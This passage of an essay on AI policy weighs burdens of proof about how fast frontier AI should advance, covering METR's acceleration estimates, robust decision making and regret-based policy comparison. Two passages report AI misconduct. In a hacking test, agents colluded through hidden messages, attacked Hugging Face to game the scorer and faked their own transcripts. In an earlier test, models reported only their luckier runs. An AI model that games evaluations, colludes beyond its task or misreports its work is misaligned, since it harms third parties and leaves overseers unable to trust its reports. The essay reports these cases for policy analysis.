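Their data can't settle which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their headcounts didn't separate researchers from other staff, and they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the near-frontier one could be badly wrong. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

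A newer model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does the same research more cheaply from AI that can take over tasks only humans could do before. This distinction is useful because a company with plenty of cheap AI coders may still be short of people who choose good projects. But the model omits bottlenecks in computing power by design, so it can't help anyone choose between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

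Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model takes 100 days, and AI is good at speeding up only the part that takes 60 of them. Even if AI cut those 60 days to zero, training would be only 2.5 times as fast. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. In one example, an AI system made a piece of chip-level code over 15% faster than the best human version by executing a similar strategy better. Humans came up with deeper ideas, such as a new training method that cut the time to train a small language model by 21%.

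### What AI can do in research now

Two studies from 2026 gave AI systems whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

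*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and reported the luckier results, so a person had to check everything. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still didn't match it, which suggests that models struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out.

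METR found a similar weakness in judgement in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI was still improving exponentially on some tasks, but that none of the evaluations AI systems designed for METR were useful, according to its staff.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests much faster progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

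Other analyses of the data gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the dispute.

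The studies of whole projects are consistent with METR's estimate. A company can speed up a lot if AI does the engineering while people choose the questions and check the answers, but the speedup is easy to overestimate. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding had been half their work and became eight times as fast, their work as a whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

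METR distrusts staff surveys partly because its own research shows that people are bad at judging how AI affects their speed. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes newer data that pointed towards a speed-up, but by then many developers didn't want to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

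### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

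In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. It expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would be ones that take a human expert three to four hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at just over three hours. METR's estimate for Anthropic also surprised people closer to the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. These misses are a reason to distrust slow forecasts for the next year or two, but they are weaker evidence about 2050.

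In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared its own staff's expectations of AI with those of the American public. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The staff know more about unreleased models. They also work in a field that suits AI unusually well, so both groups could be right about their own jobs.

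### What conflicting models do to a burden of proof

METR's estimates of how much Anthropic was speeding up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and all of them showed some speedup. A regulator who only wants companies to report how much AI contributes to their research can require that without choosing a figure. But if a rule takes effect only when progress has doubled, the figure determines whether the rule applies, and whoever relies on it should have to support it.

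Disagreement about direction is more serious. Progress accelerates if r is 1.2 and fades if it is 0.8. Averaging the two gives an r of 1 and steady progress, which happens in neither model. Whitfill and Wu's elasticities average 1.24, which would make labour and computing power mild substitutes and hide one model's estimate that they are almost perfect complements.

Each side can easily find a respectable model that supports it, which is enough to meet a burden of production but not a burden of persuasion, because the other side's model is about as good. Whichever side has the burden of persuasion therefore loses, and the default stands. A regulator could avoid this by assigning each model a probability, but if people can't agree on the probabilities either, they need another way to choose.

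Sometimes the evidence fits both models. Suppose AI suddenly doubles the speed of research at a company whose software efficiency used to double every year. The next two doublings take 11.3 months in total if r is 1.2, and 13.1 months if r is 0.8. That difference of less than two months is too small for a measurement as uncertain as METR's to detect. Even if r is 0.8, the company would take more than two and a half years to fall back to its old pace. Similarly, the failures of AI agents at whole projects are what we would expect whether AI will do research alone in two years or never.

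Evidence that is equally likely under both models shouldn't change anyone's odds between them, however dramatic it is. People who cite METR's result as proof of runaway progress, or Epoch AI's as proof that there will be none, overlook this.

More useful evidence would come from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some research teams more staff and others more computing power, to show how well one can replace the other. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish how they divide their research spending. Most of this evidence can come only from the companies, which is a good reason to give them a burden of production even if nobody can yet say which model is right.

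### Calling one model the null hypothesis

People sometimes try to settle the dispute by calling their own view the "null hypothesis". In a statistical test, researchers reject the null hypothesis only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. When the evidence is weak, they don't reject it, so the side that chooses the null hypothesis usually wins the dispute.

Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold at the point where AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In a confidential version that METR read, the company conceded that it might already have passed that point, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

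A regulator who had only METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 could reject neither a speed-up below 2 nor one of at least 2, so the choice of null hypothesis would decide whether the regulator treated the threshold of 2 as crossed. The same problem arises with r, because Ho and Whitfill's estimates rule out neither a value above 1 nor a value below it.

"Things will go on as normal" is a less neutral choice than it may sound because, like "the status quo," it is ambiguous. It could mean that AI improves at a constant rate, or that the recent acceleration continues.

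Scientists usually take "no effect" as the null hypothesis because they would rather miss some real effects than publish many false ones. A regulator may reasonably have the opposite preference. Choosing a null hypothesis therefore means choosing a default and a standard of proof, and the choice depends on the losses from each kind of mistake.

### Faster progress and the case for a restriction

Even if everybody agreed that r was above 1, they would still have to argue about what to do, because faster progress makes it more harmful both to act too late and to fall behind a rival. Whether a restriction works can also depend on the same unknown numbers. Suppose a government halves the computing power that a company may use for experiments, after AI has multiplied its research labour by 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, effective research effort falls by about half. With an elasticity of 2.58,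 it falls by only 3%, because the AI researchers make up for nearly all the missing experiments. The limit would therefore have the least effect when runaway progress is most likely. Limiting all the company's chips would be more effective, because it would also reduce the number of AI researchers the company could run, but it would restrict the company's other uses of AI.

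## Robust decision methods for choosing a default without agreed probabilities

A regulator who can't tell whether AI progress will speed up or fade can still look for a policy that would work tolerably well in both cases. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method for this called Robust Decision Making. Planners have used it on problems such as water supply, flooding and defence.

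Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, recommend robust decision methods for decisions under *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. People debating the pace of AI disagree on all three. They disagree about whether r is above 1, their estimates of the chance of extinction can differ thirtyfold, and some count future generations while others don't.

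Analysts usually settle on a forecast and then recommend the policy that suits it best. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, this can lead to gridlock if people argue about the forecast, or to overconfidence if they believe it and it is wrong. RAND's analysts instead start with a proposed policy and use computers to search for the conditions in which it would fail. Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the purpose of this computing is to make better decisions, not better predictions.

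### How the method works

Suppose a government used the method to set a default for frontier AI. Its analysts would first list the uncertainties the government can't control, such as the value of r, the share of dangerous models that tests catch, and how far behind the nearest rival is. They would list the options, from full speed to a pause, and the models that link each option to its results. They would also list measures of success, such as lives saved, economic growth and personal freedom. People don't have to agree on which measure matters most, because the analysts score every option on each one.

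A computer then works out how each option would do in hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one combination of assumptions, for example that r is 1.2, tests catch 40% of dangerous models and the rival is six months behind. Another might differ only in that r is 0.8. Because the analysts keep these futures separate, they don't have to average the conflicting models.

The analysts look for futures in which an option fails, revise the option to deal with them, and test it again. They can also add *signposts*, which are things to watch, and *triggers*, which are observable events, specified in advance, that change the policy in force. They stop when the option fails only in futures that the government is prepared to risk.

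Lempert and colleagues tried this on how the world could grow richer during the twenty-first century without ruining its environment. They began with fixed policies, including one that stayed the course and one that made a crash effort, and found that none was robust. They ended up with a policy under which governments would set environmental milestones for the next ten years and adjust their efforts every year to reach them, subject to a limit on costs. A group of RAND experts, standing in for the interested parties, then tried to think of surprises that would make it fail. In the AI debate, full speed and an unconditional pause are both fixed policies. The result is a reason to consider policies that can change, though a model of pollution can't show which AI policy is best.

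Thousands of results are too many to search by hand for the conditions that lead to failure. *Scenario discovery* uses a statistical program to find a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. In an invented example, pacing fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The program picks out the 180 futures in which r is above 1.3 and tests miss more than half of dangerous models. Pacing fails in 150 of these, so the description covers 75% of all failures, and 83% of the futures that fit it are failures. The government would learn that fast progress is mainly a problem for pacing when the tests are also bad, so better tests might prevent failure even if r turned out to be high.

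### A Californian water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it made a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it didn't consider climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and whether the agency would meet its own targets. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

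Scenario discovery traced these failures to three conditions occurring together: rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10%, water soaking into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan would do fairly well.

The agency then considered taking the same first steps but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap passed a set size. This change alone cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and water storage, which had 25 failures. Adopting every improvement on RAND's list would have removed nearly all the failures, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out.

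Nobody had estimated how likely each future was, so a plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures doesn't have a 60% chance of failing. The comparison is still useful because it showed that the adaptive plan avoided about three-quarters of the failures, without anyone having to settle how much the climate would change. The plan also won support from customers who doubted that the climate was changing. Someone who expects slow AI progress could likewise accept a measure triggered by fast progress, since they think it will never take effect.

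Another RAND study shows how much a single hidden assumption can matter. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that, without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that with almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed it. The estimated cost to taxpayers had depended on the assumption of zero compensation, which may have looked neutral, as "things will go on as normal" does for AI.

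### Planning the next step before it is needed

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in a 2013 paper. Planners using it work out how long each measure will remain good enough, which measures could follow it, and how early they would have to start preparing those later measures.

A town might raise its river dike enough to protect it until peak flows have risen by 10%. After that it will need a flood channel, which takes eight years to dig, so it must start digging well before then, perhaps when flows have risen by 5%. It also has to stop anyone from building houses where the channel would go.

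The same reasoning applies to AI, but the timing is harder. Suppose a government relies on outside tests of AI models. Once models can reliably recognise the tests, the tests will stop working and the government will need a licensing office, which takes a year to set up. If models will reach that point in two years at the present rate, the government can wait a year before it starts. If research doubles in speed, models will reach that point in one year, and the government has to start now. A trigger tied to a fixed level of capability gives less warning the faster AI improves, so the government might do better to tie it to the speed of research as well.

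Lempert and colleagues warn that flexible plans can be dishonest, because officials can promise to adapt later in order to put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. "We will pace AI if it becomes dangerous" could easily be such a promise if nobody specifies what would count as dangerous and what would happen then.

### Measuring regret

The water agency had a natural test for failure, because it knew what its plan was supposed to cost. People arguing about AI have no such figure, so they may want to compare the options with each other. One way is to calculate *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future:

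regret = score of the best policy in that future − score of the chosen policy in that future

The table gives an example with three futures. All the scores are invented. Higher is better, and the regret is in brackets.

| Policy | Slow and manageable | Fast and hard to control | Rival does not slow | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 (0) | −200 (230) | 40 (0) | 230 |
| Pacing with triggers | 85 (15) | −20 (50) | 20 (20) | 50 |
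| Pause | 40 (60) | 30 (0) | −60 (100) | 100 |

Full speed is best in two of the three futures, but in the third it scores 230 less than a pause. Although pacing isn't best in any of them, it has the smallest maximum regret, 50, so it is the choice under the *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage proposed in 1951.

A simpler rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes that rule as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. Both rules favour pacing here. Pacing's worst score is −20, so if a pause scored −15 in every future, the worst-case rule would favour the pause, even though pacing would do 100 points better in the slow future and 35 points better if the rival didn't slow. The maximum regret would then be 115 for the pause and 20 for pacing.

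The result also depends on how well pacing works when progress is fast. If pacing scored below −70 in that future instead of −20, its regret there would be more than 100, and a pause would rank first. This could happen if the triggers came too late or a developer hid the evidence that should have set them off.

### An option that nobody wants

Suppose the options also include a total ban on AI development, which scores −100 in the slow future, 90 in the fast one and −100 if the rival doesn't slow. Even if nobody involved would choose the ban, it raises the best available score in the fast future from 30 to 90, so every other policy has 60 more points of regret there.

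| Policy | Maximum regret without the ban | Maximum regret with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 230 | 290 |
| Pacing with triggers | 50 | 110 |
| Pause | 100 | 100 |
| Total ban | Not an option | 200 |

The pause now wins, although neither pacing nor the pause has become better or worse. The pause's maximum regret stays at 100 because it occurs in the future where the rival doesn't slow, and the ban does badly there. It seems irrational to switch from pacing to a pause because of a third policy that one will reject anyway. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to the rule in 1954. The rule also invites manipulation, because somebody who wanted a pause could propose a ban just to make the pause win.

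Supporters of the rule can reply that the ban is relevant, because if the government could have adopted it, people living in the fast future would have good reason to wish it had. That reply seems fair when a ban is a real possibility. If no government could enforce one, the score of 90 was never available and the ban shouldn't be on the list. But then the two sides will argue about what a government could enforce.

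A government could instead set a fixed standard for failure, as the water agency did. If it decided that no policy should score below −50 in any future, only pacing would pass, with or without the ban. Somebody would still have to choose the standard, and at −60 the pause would also pass.

It could also work out what people would have to believe to prefer each policy. With these scores, anyone who puts the probability of the fast future between 10% and 47% should expect pacing to do best, however they divide the remaining probability between the other two futures. Adding the ban doesn't change that range. Two ministers who put the probability at 15% and 40% could therefore both support pacing without settling their disagreement. A minister who put it at 5% would have a good reason to prefer full speed.

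Lempert and colleagues don't treat minimax regret as a final answer either. They report that Savage listed several defects in it: people can influence the result by lying about how seriously they take a future, the number of people who hold a view makes no difference, and an improbable disaster can sometimes count for too much. They therefore use regret to find a policy's weak points and leave the choice to the people responsible. It would be a mistake to adopt whatever the rule favours mechanically, but the switch from pacing to a pause is a useful warning that the choice depends on what happens when progress is fast.

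### A hundred climate models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, made the same calculation for climate policy with 100 models instead of three futures. They built the models by combining different published accounts of economic and population growth, the climate, the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions. They worked out the best policy for each model, then tested each policy in all 100 models.

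The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. The policy with the best expected result, if the models are treated as equally likely, reaches zero nearly thirty years later. Because minimax regret depends only on each policy's worst model, the policies were also ranked by average regret. The policy with the lowest average regret was nearly identical to the minimax regret policy until 2050.

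Fast cuts did well because emitting too much was a worse mistake than emitting too little. Emitting 500 billion tonnes too much carbon led to about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. Peak warming under the winning policy was at most 2.6°C in every model, while some other policies reached 5°C in some models.

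The method favours whichever policy avoids the largest regrets, which need not be the cautious one. In the climate study, the largest regrets came from models in which warming did lasting damage to economic growth. Rennels and colleagues also concede that they had few accounts of the cost of cutting emissions to choose from, compared with five of the damage from warming. An AI study with ten ways for a system to escape control and only one way for a delay to go wrong could favour caution because of a similar imbalance. The policies in the climate study also never change as people learn more, and that kind of adjustment is what helped the water agency most.

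### Naming the futures in which your own policy fails

Robust Decision Making requires each side to name the futures in which its own policy fails, as well as pointing out how the other's could go wrong, as it would in an ordinary debate. An official who wants to develop AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of China would have to say how that policy performs if progress is fast and the systems are hard to control. Someone who wants a pause would have to explain what happens if China keeps developing AI.

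This burden of production falls on everyone who proposes a policy, including the agnostic who says "we do not know, so carry on". Carrying on is one of the rows in the table, with a score in each future. If its supporters don't name the future in which it scores −200, their opponents can look for it, including by computer. Lempert and colleagues want people to finish the exercise knowing which futures and values they have "implicitly classed as unimportant" through their choice.

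The burden also becomes more specific, and no side has to prove that AI is safe or that it will be catastrophic. Given the invented scores, supporters of full speed would have to show that it would score above −20, pacing's score, in the fast future. Supporters of a pause would have to show that pacing would score below −70 there. Supporters of pacing would need evidence that its triggers would work in time, some of which could come from running drills or checking whether earlier warnings led anyone to act.

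A burden of persuasion remains, because someone still has to decide whether a score of −20 for pacing is believable. If the minister is undecided, the existing rules still determine what happens, but the method helps her identify which question she is undecided about.

### Who chooses the futures and the scores?

A critic can object that this only hides the burden of proof in the choice of futures and scores. Suppose a supporter of full speed adds a fourth future, in which a deadly new disease spreads within a few years and only the most advanced AI can find a cure in time. Full speed scores 500 there, pacing 100 and a pause 0. The maximum regret is now 230 for full speed, 400 for pacing and 500 for a pause, so full speed wins. A supporter of a pause could answer with a fifth future in which full speed scores −1,000, and both sides could keep adding futures indefinitely.

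The objection is largely right. If anyone can add a future, the most alarming one can determine the choice, and if the list needs approval, whoever approves it has much of the power. Scoring is no easier, since a minister who counts future generations might score full speed at −20,000 in the fast future. Lempert and colleagues accept that deciding which futures and values should count for more involves moral and political judgement.

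They recommend including doubtful futures at first, because leaving out an important one is worse than including an impossible one. People can then closely examine any future that affects the choice and remove it if it proves implausible. In the example, the disease scenario needs examining because it changes which option wins. Anyone defending its inclusion would have to explain why a cure would depend on the largest general models, and why a government that was pacing AI couldn't make an exception for medical research. If such an exception were possible, pacing might score 450 in that scenario and would win again, with a maximum regret of 50. The dispute about the burden of proof remains, but it is now about a few questions that people can investigate.

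Preferring robust policies is itself a value judgement. Lempert and colleagues admit that someone very dissatisfied with the present might care most about the few futures with huge gains, like an entrepreneur who risks everything to get rich. A patient who will die within two years unless AI produces a cure could reasonably want AI developed at full speed, even if that policy does badly in most other futures. A government acting for everyone has more reason to avoid the worst outcomes, but rationality does not require the patient to prefer a robust policy.

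### How far anyone has applied this to AI

Nobody appears to have published a full Robust Decision Making study of how fast frontier AI should advance. Such a study would test several speeds across many modelled futures and look for the conditions in which each speed fails.

The closest proposal comes from Mengesha (2026), who argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm but neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making as an alternative to relying on disputed forecasts, but doesn't simulate possible futures or calculate regret. The paper also addresses crisis response, not the pace of AI development.

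Its main practical idea is a public registry of plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside servers but can't improve itself. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred. Mengesha cites experiments in which people who wanted to prevent a disaster stopped cooperating when they didn't know how close it was. Knowing how others would respond might make people more willing to do their part.

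The registry would make companies answer a question they can now leave vague, and it could be extended to cover pace by including what each company would do if research doubled in speed. But Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they don't intend to follow. Interested parties could also capture the choice of scenarios, with companies trying to narrow the list of threats and officials trying to widen their own powers.

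RAND's many 2026 publications on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, share some of the method's aims but mostly use other techniques. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. This strategy is robust in spirit, but it is inspired by the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and Frelinger and Mueller say it is not meant to win the AGI race or restrict its pace. A regulator would need a different method to decide whether to allow a training run.

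*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes closer by comparing four hypothetical futures between radical abundance and cataclysm. All four assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, but they differ in how much of those benefits accidents and misuse destroy. Jackson argues that a country which copes well with AI accidents could overtake one that develops advanced AI first. If so, losing the race would do less harm than people fear, and a pause should score better than −60 when the rival doesn't slow. But four short narratives can't show which combinations of conditions would make the strategy fail.

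In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues for restraint and resilience mainly because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. He adds that the strategy has "shock absorbers" in case the change is more sudden. An analyst using Robust Decision Making would ask how sudden the change could be before the shock absorbers failed. A study that RAND publicised in February 2026 addresses pace more directly, using game theory to examine whether the United States and China should race or cooperate.

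RAND also runs exercises called Infinite Potential, in which officials and experts spend two hours dealing with an imagined AI crisis. Girven counts 52 sessions based on nine scenarios. In the ten sessions that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Infinite Potential*, 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Their recommendations depended on their views about a few questions, such as whether AI transforms the biological threat or only adds to it, and whether to restrict models or go after dangerous groups. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, draws on 26 games about economic disruption. Such exercises help identify the uncertainties and options an analysis should include and show how people hesitate under pressure, but they can't show how a policy would perform in hundreds of futures.

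RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes a search for "no regret" investments, which would benefit society whether or not a particular risk appears. Better disease surveillance might be one. Choosing a pace for AI is harder, because every speed in the invented table has some regret in at least one future.

Other organisations have done parts of this work. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, assess eleven economic policies partly by how well they would hold up across different scenarios, but none is a policy on the speed of AI development. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues for an American strategy that would work in eight different worlds, on the grounds that confident arguments about AI policy rest on hidden assumptions about which world we are in. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) is about pace, but it describes in detail a single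 future, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

A full study could start from existing models. Analysts could vary r and the elasticity of substitution to generate fast and slow futures, use Bostrom's model to estimate what people lose by waiting, and vary how many dangerous AI models the tests catch. Pacing would be harder to score in the fast future, because no government has tried it yet.

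## What moves a default, and against whom

In 2026 the default moved in both directions, after an attack by AI agents, a withdrawn promise, two essays and an agreement at the White House. Nobody set the pace of AI by simulating possible futures. To judge each shift, we need to know who had to show what before and after it, and what justified the change.

### New evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents assigned those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for each other in the system that supplied their software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this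 way. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some risked ruining their own chances by running experiments to get information for the group. Others worked out how to fake parts of their own transcripts, and METR found successful fakes, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

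The scale surprised people, who had thought only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). One agent could be a fluke, but it is hard to call hundreds of agents dividing up the work a fluke. Still, they were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, and the ones that first looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

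Before July, someone who feared that people would lose control of AI had to show that agents would behave like this outside an experiment designed to provoke it. Now a developer that runs thousands of agents together has to explain why the same thing couldn't happen at its company. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

That shift seems justified, because developers hold the evidence about their own agents and one well-documented case is enough to show that a type of danger is real. Putting the burden on every company with similar agents is also fair, because if only OpenAI faced it, the others would learn to keep quiet about their incidents. METR's investigators similarly worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions,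 though they stand by their conclusions.

Amodei also fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July attack can't establish this, because the forecast depends on how fast capabilities grow, and the models of AI progress give different estimates of that. Anyone who wants a slowdown on these grounds still has to defend the forecast.

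### A trigger set in advance

A company can also decide beforehand what evidence would shift the burden of proof. In an *if-then commitment*, it promises to put specific safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would secure the model against theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. Critics have to show that a model is dangerous until it reaches that capability, after which the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

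Someone also has to bear the burden of proof when it is unclear whether a model has reached the trigger. Anthropic took on that burden in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. If its rule had required proof that the model had crossed the threshold, the same test results would not have led to the stricter protections.

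Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its first scaling policy, from 2023, to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitment to pause, which moved the default back towards continuing. Since then, people who want the company to stop have had to persuade it, or persuade governments to make all its rivals stop too.

One can reasonably argue for dropping the commitment, since a less careful company may take the lead if a careful one pauses. But this argument is about competition, and gives no reason to think that a model past the old trigger needs less evidence of safety. The company that decided to drop the commitment also gained from dropping it.

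Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* helps explain why such promises may get harder to keep. While progress depends on buying more chips, a company can fairly easily rule out that a rival is racing ahead in secret. If progress comes mainly from AI systems doing research, companies lose that reassurance, and one that has promised to stop will have more reason to fear falling behind.

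*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still contains something like an if-then commitment. Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But the trigger is a change in the company's own opinion, which outsiders can't observe.

### Answering the other side's question

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense because its supporters couldn't say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In his September 2026 essay he compares slowing down to study their alignment with trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

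Supporters of a pause used to have to explain what the extra time was for. Amodei now thinks that question has an answer. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two", and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, opponents now have to explain why this research would fail, or why it isn't worth the delay.

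He is a little unfair to the 2023 letter, which did call on companies and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols and have outsiders audit them. Tests on the models of the day might have taught them little, but a government can train auditors and set up a regulator without a dangerous model to practise on. One that had started then would have had both by July 2026.

Amodei's own answer is better, but it depends on getting the year or two. He has since proposed, as his main mechanism, a waiting period of at least 60 days for each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that this would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months. The forecaster Eli Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), written for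 the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei has explained what the time is for, but he still has to show that his measures would provide enough of it.

People rarely put the same question to those who want to go faster. A company that gains six months on its rivals could also say how it will use that time, and "stay ahead" isn't much of an answer unless the company explains what the lead would let it do.

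### A delay that ends by itself

Under the waiting period, a company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait a set time before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes passages from the essay in which Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says a qualified agency should be able to lengthen the legal period substantially.

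Anthropic's staff could previously use a new model in research without waiting. By default, the company now waits 14 days. After that it can use the model unless someone has given it a reason not to, and Anthropic itself judges that reason. Because the delay ends automatically, the final burden of proof remains on those who object.

The 60-day clock in American drug law before 1962 had the same weakness, and a reviewer stopped thalidomide only by repeatedly asking for more data. Amodei's proposed law would allow that kind of persistence, because the agency could extend the wait and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, including one for internal use. Embedded evaluators would also have two or three months to look for problems. The wait would then help critics meet a burden of production, even if they still bore the burden of persuasion.

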